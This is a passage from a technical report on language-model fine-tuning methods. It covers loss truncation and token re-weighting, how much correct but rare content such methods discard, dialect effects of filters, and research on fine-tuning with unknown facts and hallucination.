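| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 55.3 / 80.7 | 65.5 / 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 36.4 / 68.2 | 39.4 / 72.7 |

Here DFT did worse in math than ordinary training on all three models, by 3.7 to 11.2 points. The difference was greatest for Qwen2.5-32B, which also had the most to learn from these solutions. We would expect this if many of the improbable tokens were correct and useful. The studies differ in their models as well as their data, so correct answers may not fully explain the reversal.

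Diao and colleagues were mainly interested in the general scores, because fine-tuning on one subject often makes a model worse at others. They trace this forgetting to "confident conflicts", tokens that get a low probability when the model's prediction has low entropy. In these cases the model gives a high probability to some other token. When they masked the tokens in the lowest 15% on both measures, the forgetting almost disappeared, but they found that a hard mask also made the model learn the target subject poorly.

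EAFT therefore uses a soft weight: the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens divided by its maximum, $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. In the earlier example of a reference token with a probability of 0.05, the weight is 1 if the remaining 0.95 is spread evenly over 19 tokens, and 0.07 if it is all on one other token. DFT would give a weight of 0.05 in both cases. Like Error Norm Truncation, EAFT distinguishes a model that spreads its probability over many tokens from one that concentrates it on a different token.

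Diao and colleagues argue that methods based on probability alone risk amplifying the harmful updates. This can't be right for DFT, because its weight of 0.05 shrinks the update on a confident conflict slightly more than EAFT's weight does. Yet DFT lowered the general scores more than ordinary training did on two of the three models, so confident conflicts are unlikely to be the only source of forgetting.

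A reference token that conflicts with the model's prediction can also be correct. In Diao and colleagues' own example, the model predicts "ball" but the reference uses "truncated icosahedron", which describes a soccer ball's shape more exactly.

Unlike the other losses, EAFT sets its weight from the model's prediction, regardless of which token the reference contains. In the A/B/C example, it scales the gradients for A, B and C by the same factor, so the balance stays at 60/30/10 and C keeps its 10% whether it is an error or a rare correct answer. But the model learns more slowly where it is confident. If it gives "longer" a probability of 0.95 where the article and the reference correctly have "shorter", EAFT corrects it at about a fifteenth of the usual rate. The weight grows as the model becomes less certain, so the model can still learn a correction that recurs often enough, but probably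 not one that appears only once.

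## How much correct content is lost

The headline-generation experiment that introduced loss truncation must have discarded at least 38% of the sound headlines. Kang and Hashimoto used a drop fraction of 0.6, so training dropped 60 of every 100 headlines, but only 35 of every 100 contained unsupported facts. Even if training dropped all 35, the other 25 dropped headlines (42% of those dropped) came from the 65 sound ones.

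This is calculated from the paper's figures, which don't include how many of the dropped headlines were sound. The 35% is an estimate from 300 headlines, and the true share could plausibly be from 30% to 40%. The minimum loss would be 43% of the sound headlines if the share is 30%, and 33% if it is 40%.

A real cutoff also misses some flawed headlines and drops sound ones in their place. If a share $f$ of the headlines is flawed and the cutoff catches a share $r$ of those, the share of sound headlines that training drops is

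$$\frac{c - r f}{1 - f}$$

The table applies this to 100 headlines, 35 of them flawed. The first row assumes that 80% of the dropped headlines are flawed, about the rate that Kang and Hashimoto found at the highest losses. The 28 in the second row is also an assumption.

| Headlines dropped | Flawed ones dropped | Sound ones dropped | Share of sound ones dropped | Flawed share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
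| 20, imperfect cutoff | 16 | 4 | 6% | 24% |
| 60, imperfect cutoff | 28 | 32 | 49% | 18% |
| 60, perfect cutoff | 35 | 25 | 38% | 0% |
| 60, at random | 21 | 39 | 60% | 35% |

In this example, raising the drop fraction from 0.2 to 0.6 removes 12 more flawed headlines at the cost of 28 more sound ones. The smaller fraction is a realistic choice. When Ji and colleagues fine-tuned BART on the same dataset, they tried drop fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and got the best ROUGE-L with 0.2. (That score rewards overlap with the references, including their unsupported details, so it may favor dropping less.)

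### An error and a truth with the same loss

The general argument that a loss cutoff discards correct content has four steps:

1. A loss cutoff decides whether to keep an item, such as a text or a token, by comparing its loss with a single number.
2. Some errors have the same loss as some correct items.
3. The cutoff therefore treats the error and the correct item alike, and either keeps both or drops both.
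4. So a cutoff low enough to drop the error also drops the correct item, along with every correct item that has a higher loss.

The first premise is true by definition for loss truncation and its token-level version, but not for methods that use other evidence, such as Rho-1. The second premise is empirical, and there is good evidence for it. Li and colleagues, who introduced Error Norm Truncation, labeled Gigaword headlines word by word, and the losses of supported and unsupported words overlapped.

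Rare content makes it harder to tell correct from incorrect content by loss. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) examined the practice of keeping low-loss examples on image datasets where a few classes supply most of the images. Networks learn the common classes first and tend to mistake rare ones for them. A correct label on a rare image then has a high loss, much as a wrong label would, so loss no longer indicates which labels are wrong. Similarly, a correct but unusual surname has a high loss when a language model expects a common one.

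The argument is valid, but how much correct content a cutoff discards depends on how common errors are among the high-loss items. If four out of five items above the cutoff are errors, it discards one correct item for every four errors, which many developers would accept. In the token-level experiment on XSum summaries, however, at least six of every ten dropped tokens were probably correct.

During the hot start, the model trains on every example before truncation begins, so it may already have learned most of what the sound examples contain. This is a good defense of truncation for regular content, such as grammar and the usual wording of a headline, which the remaining examples continue to reinforce. It is a weaker defense for rare content. If a correct fact still has a high loss after the hot start, the model hasn't learned to predict it well, and few of the remaining examples will help.

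Another reply is that the first premise fails if a method uses more than one loss per item. The survey *Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition* (2023) cites one study in which the size of the loss could not separate clean from mislabeled examples in rare classes, and another in which the curve of the loss over training could. Two items with the same loss at one point in training may have had different losses earlier. This is promising, but it supports a different method, not a single cutoff.

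The problem also occurs outside language models. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warns that examples a classifier gets wrong may be exceptions to a general rule rather than noise, and describes how to distinguish the two as a key question. In its experiments, several classifiers voted on which examples to remove. Removing only the examples that every classifier got wrong discarded little good data but kept more bad data. Removing those that a majority got wrong made the two kinds of mistake at more similar rates.

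### Precision and recall

Precision and recall describe the loss of content from the side of the model's outputs. In their simplest form, they depend only on which texts have a probability above zero:

$$\text{precision} = \sum_{y:\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)>0} \hat p(y), \qquad \text{recall} = \sum_{y:\,\hat p(y)>0} p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

In the A/B/C example (60%, 30% and 10%), a model that always answers A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6. A model that always answers C also has a precision of 1, even if C is a mistake, because precision counts any answer that appears in the references as correct.

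This version is of little use for real language models, because softmax gives every text some probability, however small, and recall is then always 1. Verine and colleagues therefore use a version that compares the sizes of the probabilities:

$$\alpha_\lambda = \sum_y \min\big(\lambda\, p_{\text{ref}}(y),\ \hat p(y)\big), \qquad \beta_\lambda = \frac{\alpha_\lambda}{\lambda}$$

Each value of $\lambda$ gives a precision $\alpha_\lambda$ and a recall $\beta_\lambda$, and these pairs form a curve. A high $\lambda$ emphasizes outputs that the data do not support, and a low $\lambda$ emphasizes data that the model fails to cover. At $\lambda = 1$, precision and recall both equal 1 minus the total variation distance.

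Their result that truncation optimizes precision at a fixed recall of $1-c$ follows in a few lines. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of the examples that training keeps. No text can be more than $1/(1-c)$ times as common among the kept examples as in the full data, so with $\lambda = 1/(1-c)$, $\lambda\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is at least $p_t(y)$ for every text. Therefore

$$\alpha_\lambda \ge \sum_y \min\big(p_t(y), \hat p(y)\big) = 1 - \mathrm{TV}(p_t, \hat p) \ge 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \hat p)}$$

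where the last step is Pinsker's inequality. Recall is $1-c$ times this precision. As the model fits the kept data better, precision approaches 1 and recall approaches $1-c$, which is 0.4 at the drop fraction of the headline experiment.

These steps work for any choice of dropped examples. In the A/B/C example with $c = 0.1$, dropping every C and dropping an equal number of A's both allow a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.9, but only dropping A's leaves a model that can produce all three answers. Truncation therefore guarantees a recall of at least $1-c$.

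### Stories

Verine and colleagues tested story writing on WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts and the stories people wrote for them. They converted 2,000 generated and 2,000 human stories into vectors and drew a region around each story that reached to its fourth-nearest neighbor in the same set. Precision is the share of generated stories that fall inside the human regions, and recall is meant to measure the share of human stories that fall inside the generated regions. MAUVE, another automatic score, is higher when generated and human texts have more similar distributions.

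| Training | Precision | Recall | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.4 | 8.9 | 0.104 |
| Truncation, $c = 0.25$ | 85.5 | 8.9 | 0.074 |
| Reverse truncation | 85.5 | 9.3 | 0.073 |
| GOLD | 99.3 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| TaiLr | 83.9 | 9.3 | 0.087 |
| c-Div | 54.2 | 11.9 | 0.068 |
| λ-PR | 81.3 | 12.6 | 0.096 |

Truncation left the measured recall unchanged, while GOLD reduced it almost to zero. Truncation also lowered MAUVE, but reverse truncation, which skips the stories the model finds easiest, lowered it just as much, so the drop is not good evidence that the model missed the hardest stories.

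The small differences in this table mean little. With 2,000 stories, chance would typically move a recall of 8.9 by about 0.6 points. A second measurement, apparently of the same ordinary model, gave a precision of 84.8 and a recall of 8.6. Using that precision as the baseline removes most of truncation's gain in precision. The measure is also too coarse to detect the loss of individual facts or names, since replacing an unusual name with a common one would hardly change the vector for a whole story.

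Cutting off improbable tokens during generation lost more correct content. Top-$p$ sampling with $p = 0.8$ raised precision to 88.6 but lowered recall to 3.3. This matches the headline experiment, where loss truncation kept more diversity than top-$k$ or top-$p$ sampling.

### Rare but correct equations

Another experiment by Verine and colleagues comes closer to testing the loss of correct content. They trained a small transformer on 25,000 equations, each giving the product of two two-digit numbers modulo 97 (the remainder after division by 97). They made some equations rare by drawing certain leading digits less often. The rare equations are as correct as the common ones, and a program can check every output. Precision is the share of generated equations that are correct, and recall reflects how many different correct equations the model produces.

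They report that truncation, GOLD and TaiLr all improved precision in this task but lowered recall. Since the training data contained no planted errors, the missing equations were correct. This is direct evidence that these methods suppress correct content, though in a very simple setting where truncation had nothing useful to remove.

Li and colleagues, however, found evidence against widespread suppression of correct text. They trained GPT-2-large from scratch on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity on held-out articles. Loss truncation lowered perplexity from 25.88 to 24.64, a drop of about 0.05 in average log loss per token. Log loss is very high when a model gives correct text almost no probability, so widespread suppression should have raised perplexity. The average could still hide higher losses on rare names, and truncation may have helped mainly by reducing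 overfitting, since the model went through the articles five times.

### Training for recall instead

Verine and colleagues designed the last two methods in the story table, c-Div and λ-PR, as losses that favor recall, like their reverse truncation. c-Div multiplies each token's loss by a negative power of its probability. In the story experiment the power was −0.4, so a token with a probability of 0.01 got more than six times the weight of a token with a probability near 1. λ-PR starts from TaiLr's weights but leaves out tokens whose probability is already above a threshold.

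On stories, λ-PR raised recall from 8.9 to 12.6 with almost no change in precision. c-Div also raised recall, but nearly half of its stories fell outside the human regions.

The results on MathQA-Python, a set of simple programming problems, are harder to interpret. Precision there is the share of problems that the model solves in one attempt. Recall is the share it solves at least once in 100 attempts minus the share it solves in one, so recall can rise simply because single attempts get worse. Adding the two numbers gives the share solved within 100 attempts:

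| Model and training | Precision | Recall | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, ordinary | 42.0 | 36.6 | 78.6 |
| OLMo, reverse truncation | 29.8 | 43.3 | 73.1 |
| OLMo, c-Div | 30.1 | 46.1 | 76.2 |
| OLMo, λ-PR | 6.4 | 48.1 | 54.5 |
| Llama, ordinary | 8.8 | 39.0 | 47.8 |
| Llama, c-Div | 8.2 | 43.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama, λ-PR | 8.3 | 42.1 | 50.4 |

Every loss that favored recall reduced the number of problems OLMo could solve at all, but both losses tested with the Llama model increased the number it could solve.

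These losses don't distinguish truth from error any better than truncation does. In the A/B/C example, c-Div with the same power raises C's share from 10% to about 15%, whether C is a rare truth or a mistake. Training for recall therefore makes sense when the references are mostly sound, but it would amplify unsupported details in data like XSum.

### Shorter stories

Length is the clearest case of truncation removing content for a reason unrelated to errors. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned BART on WritingPrompts with one epoch of ordinary training and four of truncation. The model's stories averaged 384 tokens, a quarter fewer than the 511 after ordinary training alone. Ji and colleagues attribute this to truncation dropping long training stories, which tend to have a high total loss even when they are well written.

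They used a drop fraction of only 0.1, so a large effect on the outputs doesn't require dropping a large share of the data. The other scores got worse as well:

| Training | BLEU-1 | Distinct four-word sequences | Repetition | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.85 | 84.28 | 10.31 | 56.42 |
| Truncation | 19.49 | 76.51 | 13.41 | 45.35 |

BLEU fell partly because it penalizes outputs that are too short. Length probably doesn't explain the loss of variety, because shorter texts usually repeat themselves less. Ji and colleagues warn more generally that dropping whole sequences may systematically remove some kinds of text.

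By contrast, recall was unchanged in Verine and colleagues' test on the same dataset, even though their drop fraction was larger, at 0.25. One likely reason is that their learning rate was 0.000001, a hundredth of Ji and colleagues', so truncation could not move the model as far from what it had learned before.

A developer could compare long stories only with other long stories by setting a separate loss cutoff for each range of lengths. Averaging the loss over tokens instead would make short errors harder to detect.

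### Names, dialects and groups of people

If a model predicts one group's writing less well, applying the same loss cutoff to all text will drop more of that group's writing. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes DeepMind's Gopher models, compared perplexity on two sets of tweets, one aligned with African American English and the other with White American English. Perplexity was higher on the African American English set at every model size. Larger models improved on both sets at about the same rate, so the gap did not close.

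Even a moderate gap in average loss between two dialects can make a cutoff drop a much larger share of texts from one than from the other. Suppose losses in both dialects follow bell curves of the same width, but one dialect's average is half a standard deviation higher. A cutoff that drops 10% of the texts in the lower-loss dialect then drops 22% of those in the other, even if errors are equally common in both.

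This is an inference, because none of the truncation experiments reports results by dialect. The nearest evidence comes from studies of the filters developers apply to web text before training.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) applied ten such filters to websites whose creators had written a page about themselves. One filter resembles a loss cutoff because it scores each page by its perplexity under a simple model of five-word sequences trained on Wikipedia.

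When this filter removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it removed 24% of fashion pages and 23% of pages from online stores. Among pages on topics that the filters often removed, Lucy and colleagues found many lists of product names and specifications, which are hard to predict but not wrong. The perplexity filter also tended to give lower scores to people in less prestigious occupations, though the relationship was small. Nearly all the filters favored individuals' pages over those of organizations, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with the scores of its pages.

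Filters that don't use loss can have larger effects. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that a list of blocked words removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. Replacing the loss with another signal therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment of dialects. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that training a filter on examples of good text involves a value judgment about what counts as good. Rho-1 involves the same judgment, because its curated text determines which improbable tokens the model learns.

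The clearest evidence for languages with little training data comes from down-weighting rather than truncation. Weighting tokens by their probability lowered scores on seven such languages. Li and colleagues tested loss truncation on a single model that translated from English into eight languages, and the average BLEU score fell slightly, from 30.1 to 29.9. But they used a million sentence pairs for each language, so none of the eight was rare in the training data.

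A good average score can hide the loss of correct content. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) evaluates its filters by the performance of a classifier trained on the filtered data, and warns that filtering might remove a minority class or group entirely.

### Telling removal from suppression

The most direct way to measure how much correct content truncation drops is to have annotators check random samples of dropped and kept texts without knowing which are which. They would mark false statements separately from true ones that the source doesn't support. With 300 dropped texts, the estimated share of flawed ones would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Kang and Hashimoto already had labels and losses for their 300 headlines, so counting the sound headlines with losses above their cutoff would have taken little extra work.

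Labels show which content was removed from the training signal, but a model may still reproduce a fact it learned during the hot start. Checking this requires testing the model on rare correct cases, such as articles with an unusual place name that belongs in the summary. Researchers could also plant errors and rare truths in the training data at the same frequency, and adjust them until their losses match after the hot start. If truncation then makes both equally uncommon in the outputs, it is suppressing rare content whether or not it is correct, and any benefit depends on errors outnumbering truths at that loss.

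*Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automated filters on equal numbers of web texts aligned with African American and White American English. Researchers could run a loss cutoff on similarly matched samples to see whether it drops one dialect more often, and annotators could check whether errors explain any difference.

All of these tests need a comparison with random dropping that uses the same number of examples, mix of lengths and amount of training. Random dropping leaves the proportions of flawed and rare texts unchanged on average, so any difference comes from the selection. Li and colleagues made this comparison for translation and found that dropping high-loss sentences gave better BLEU scores than dropping sentences at random. To distinguish removing flaws from suppressing rare correct content, the comparison would have to report errors and rare correct cases separately. If the cutoff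 mainly removes flaws, the model would make fewer errors than one trained with random dropping and do about as well on the rare cases. If the cutoff suppresses rare content, the model would do worse on those cases.

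## Whether correct but unfamiliar content should be trained on

Training on a true statement can make a model less accurate if the model has no information showing that the statement is true. This report has so far treated dropping correct content, such as the accurate headlines that truncation discards, as a drawback, but whether it is one depends partly on what "correct" means.

### Three meanings of "correct"

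Content can be true, supported by the source, or known to the model, and it often meets only some of these conditions. Researchers also differ on what counts as factual. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call a summary factual if it is consistent with its input, whether or not it is true. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true, but note that the field has no consensus on whether to do so. "Known" usually means that the model gives the right answer when asked.

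| Content | True | Supported | Known |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thursday" in a headline, with no day in the article | yes | no | no |
| "Jean-Claude" where the article has only "Mr Juncker" | yes | no | yes |
| "Peeblesshire", a county that the article names | yes | yes | perhaps not |
| A mistake in the article that the summary repeats | no | yes | no |

Log loss comes closest to measuring the last column, although a model can also predict an unfamiliar word by copying it from the source. A loss cutoff will therefore tend to drop "Thursday" and keep "Jean-Claude", even though both are true and the source supports neither.

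Dropping "Thursday" may be a good thing even if the day is correct. Suppose the Microsoft software in Kang and Hashimoto's example did come out on a Thursday, all the training headlines are true, and one in ten gives the correct day when the article doesn't. A model trained on them learns to add a day to one headline in ten, but it has to guess the day. If news falls evenly on the five working days, about ten of every 100 new headlines will have an added day, and about eight of those days will be wrong.

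### True details that the article lacks

Some of the information that models add to summaries is true. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) examined 2,838 names, dates and other entities in 800 summaries that BART wrote for XSum articles. Annotators found that 862 of these added something the article did not contain, and checked them online. Of the 862, 441 (51%) were true, and the other 421 were false or could not be verified. In one true case, the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker.

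The journalists' additions were presumably almost all true, so the model had learned to add details from mostly true examples, but it then got about half of them right. Some of what it learned was still useful. Cao and colleagues trained one model to fill in missing entities in XSum summaries and another to do the same for CNN/DailyMail. Many of the true additions had a high probability under the XSum model and a very low probability under the CNN/DailyMail model, which suggests that BART had learned these facts from the XSum training set. Dropping every unsupported detail would remove Juncker's title, which stays the same across articles for years, along with the day of the week, which changes.

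They also tried to keep the true additions while removing the false ones. A classifier labeled each entity true or false based on its probability with and without the article, and training penalized the entities labeled false. The table's two middle columns show this same classifier's labels, while DAE is a separate automatic checker of support.

| Training on XSum | ROUGE-1 | Entities judged true | Judged true but unsupported | DAE |
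|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.1 | 82.8% | 21.4% | 34.6 |
| Loss truncation, $c = 0.3$ | 44.1 | 83.9% | 21.3% | 36.4 |
| Loss truncation, $c = 0.7$ | 42.7 | 84.1% | 20.7% | 38.8 |
| Penalty on false entities | 43.0 | 92.5% | 22.4% | 40.8 |

Truncation hardly reduced either the true or the false additions. The penalty's large lead in the second column is partly circular, because the classifier used for scoring also guided the training. On DAE, the penalty leads truncation by only two points. In a test on the annotated summaries, 29% of the entities the classifier labeled as false additions were not false additions. These errors probably include rare true names, since the classifier treats low probability as a sign of falsehood.

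### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

A model given a question without a source text can answer only from what it has already learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training a model on true answers it does not know. They used Google's 2023 model PaLM 2-S and simple questions, such as who founded an organization. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time recording its most probable answer and 16 sampled answers. If no answer from any set was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

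The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After that, accuracy fell as it learned the rest. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half of the set is unknown and the model has learned only the known half, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well lowers the accuracy to 36.4%.

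Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference when training stopped at the peak, but it prevented nearly all of the decline when training ran for 50 passes. This is probably the best argument for using loss truncation to handle facts. After a short hot start, the model has learned the known facts while the unknown ones still have a high loss, so a cutoff should remove mostly the unknown ones. The study did not test this.

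It also reports that training only on facts the model always got right gave 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for facts the model got right some of the time, which is a reason not to cut too much unfamiliar content. The gain came mostly from test questions that the model also got right only some of the time, so training on partly familiar examples seems to help it answer such questions more reliably.

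*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the false answers. A model has trouble learning the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, but it can still lower its loss by learning what such answers look like. It then gives a "blind guess" that resembles those answers whenever a question is unfamiliar. To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C. A model that adds "Thursday" to a headline is making the same kind of guess.

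### Later tests

These two studies used models that are now old, but later work has reproduced the main effect. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest model's accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. Accuracy did not fall when the training data excluded the unknown facts.

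Kaplan and colleagues disagree with the earlier studies about what causes the damage. They taught the model up to a million invented places, each with a country. When the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", accuracy on real places fell by as much as 39 points. When the names were random codes, it fell by at most 4, although the model had learned just as many unknown facts. If the damage came from a general habit of guessing, the form of the names should not matter. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. This does not refute Kang and colleagues' blind-guess explanation, which covers questions the model could never answer, because Kaplan and colleagues tested facts the model used to know.

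The harm from training on unknown facts also depends on how they are spread across types of fact. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the birth years, death years, university subjects and universities of fictional people, then fine-tuned it on questions about these kinds of facts. When all the birth years in the fine-tuning data belonged to people new to the model, its accuracy on known people's birth years was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% after fine-tuning on known facts only. Accuracy on death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%. The harm was much smaller if some of the birth years in the fine-tuning data were known. Even a small overall share of unknown facts can therefore do damage if they make up all the examples of one type, and a single drop fraction for the whole dataset does not account for this.

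Dang and colleagues repaired most of the damage by ending training with known examples. When these made up 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts. Loss truncation also ends training with text that is relatively familiar to the model, so it might have a similar benefit.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, extended the test to long answers. They varied the share of known claims in about 1,800 ordinary chatbot answers, kept about 300 refusals the same, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on each version. The table shows the results for biographies the models wrote of 500 people.

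| Known claims in training | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Removing all the unknown claims helped, but having half the claims known was hardly better than having none known. This differs from the linear effect in the earlier study and suggests that a filter has to be thorough to change how a model writes, at least in this setting. The more accurate model also refused most often and stated the fewest correct facts.

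### Feldman's case for learning one-off examples

The case for keeping unfamiliar content comes from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), a theoretical paper about classification. In its model, the data come from many groups, such as different species within the class "bird". All members of a group have the same label, but the learner has no information about how common each group is. A group that appears only once in the training data may be an oddity that will hardly ever recur, or an uncommon group that makes up a noticeable share of future data. One example is not enough to distinguish the two, so a learner that ignores the oddities also ignores the uncommon groups.

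Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. Eighty percent of the data come from common groups, and the rest come equally from the two kinds of group in this table:

| Kind of group | Number of groups | Share of data, each | Groups seen exactly once | Errors avoided by learning them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 100 | 0.1% | 37 | 3.7 points |
| Very rare | 10,000 | 0.001% | 99 | 0.1 points |

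Nearly three-quarters of the one-off examples are almost worthless. But a learner that gets all 136 wrong will have an error rate 3.8 points higher than necessary, if nothing else in the data reveals their labels. Feldman proves a general version:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{one-off examples the learner gets wrong})$$

where $\tau_1$ is the expected share of the data that comes from a group seen once, here about 0.00028. For a standard long-tailed distribution with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are one-offs, and failing to fit the data costs about 7 points.

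The argument still works when some labels are wrong, provided that the label in the data is the most likely one. The harm from ignoring a one-off example is then proportional to that label's lead in probability over the next most likely label. If one-off labels are right 80% of the time and the best alternative is right 10% of the time, the harm falls from 3.8 points to about 2.6. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, describes mislabeled examples as "statistically indistinguishable" during training from useful examples of rare groups. This fact counts against a loss cutoff, but Feldman's reasoning also starts from it. He concludes that a learner should fit both kinds of example, as long as errors are the minority.

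In experiments on images, removing memorized examples lowered accuracy significantly, which supports this. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts both as support, but warns that memorizing errors can do harm when there are many and that it's unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets.

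### From labels to text

Feldman's argument applies to text only where an example helps with later cases. "Peeblesshire" helps if it teaches a summarizer to copy unfamiliar place names from articles. Juncker's title helps because later articles will mention him. "Thursday" does not help, because the next article with no date may be about something that happened on a Monday. In the theory's terms, articles with no date do not share a label, so learning one does not help predict the others. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples also lets a model combine them in new cases.

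A classifier also has to choose a label, so it loses nothing by guessing, whereas a summarizer can leave a detail out and a chatbot can answer "I don't know". If a false statement is worse than an omission, leaving a rare fact unlearned can be sensible even when learning it would slightly raise the number of right answers.

Gekhman and colleagues' experiments on unknown facts measured the harm to other answers but not the benefit of the new facts themselves, because they tested no fact that had appeared in training. Kaplan and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the two. With ordinary fine-tuning, their smallest model learned about 95% of 8,000 new facts, or 7,600, but lost 15% of the similar facts it had already learned. If all facts are equally valuable, this is a net loss for a model that had already learned more than about 50,000 such facts, though a company that needs those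 particular 8,000 might still accept it.

### Alternatives to dropping

For the Microsoft headline, the simplest remedy is to add the publication date to the input, so the model can learn to work out "Thursday" instead of guessing. The date must also be available when the model is in use. For other facts, a retrieval system can find relevant passages and add them to the input. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval or further pretraining better suited to new facts than fine-tuning, because a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a fact reliably and fine-tuning datasets are comparatively small.

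Another option is to rewrite the reference text, which preserves more of it than dropping whole sentences with unsupported entities. Becker and colleagues' method, Recall Rewrite, does this in four steps:

1. A stronger model splits each reference answer into claims and writes five questions about each claim that depends on knowledge.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two questions produce an answer that agrees with it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it.
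4. The stronger model rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

They compared this with UNIT-cut, an existing method that removes claims that the base model gives a low probability. The table again shows results for 500 biographies. The numbers of unsupported claims can be calculated from the other figures.

| Reference answers | Refusals | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Share correct |
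|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the correct ones. UNIT-cut, which is more similar to loss truncation, removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the correct ones. This is encouraging evidence that filtering by probability can reduce errors without suppressing correct content. However, the test only counts correct claims, so it would not show whether common facts had replaced rare ones. Recall Rewrite also made the model too cautious elsewhere. In an instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of the refused prompts were requests for creative writing.

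A developer can also keep the unfamiliar question and replace its answer with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues did this for the unknown half of a training set. With training stopped at its best point, the results on all test questions work out as follows:

| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

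The model lost about seven right answers in every hundred and avoided about 35 wrong ones. The "I don't know" labels have to go on unfamiliar questions specifically. When Kang and colleagues put the same number of labels on randomly chosen questions, the model did not become more likely to say "I don't know" as questions became less familiar. Dropping the unfamiliar examples would remove both the facts and the training that teaches the model to say "I don't know" when a question is unfamiliar.

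If the new facts are needed, Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation keeps them in the training data. They train the model for one epoch on known facts and save a copy. They then train on all the facts, with an added penalty when the model's predictions move away from the copy's. The model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15. It is therefore possible to protect what a model knows without dropping the new facts. But self-distillation would probably not solve the "Thursday" problem, because the model would still train on days it cannot know.

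### Where the model first learns its facts

A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, so a fact that is unfamiliar at that stage may be one it has not yet had the chance to learn. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains why rare facts are already at a disadvantage. A fact's total contribution to the weight updates is proportional to how often it appears, and updates from more common text can overwrite it between appearances. An improbable token has a large gradient each time it occurs, but it seldom occurs, and a loss cutoff would remove some of those few occurrences.

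Repeating a fact in varied wording helps a model learn it. To teach the model about fictional people, Dang and colleagues further pretrained it on up to 50 versions of each biography. A typical fine-tuning set states a fact only once, so dropping it there loses less.

Unknown facts can still do harm during pretraining. In another test, Dang and colleagues used further pretraining on questions and answers in which all the birth years were unknown. Accuracy on known birth years was 56.0%, compared with 65.5% when the facts were known. With a batch size of 1 instead of 16, which means far more updates, the accuracies were 1.9% and 41.9%. The amount of training on one unfamiliar type of fact seems to matter more than whether the stage is called pretraining. Ordinary web text usually mixes familiar and unfamiliar facts of the same type, which should limit the damage.

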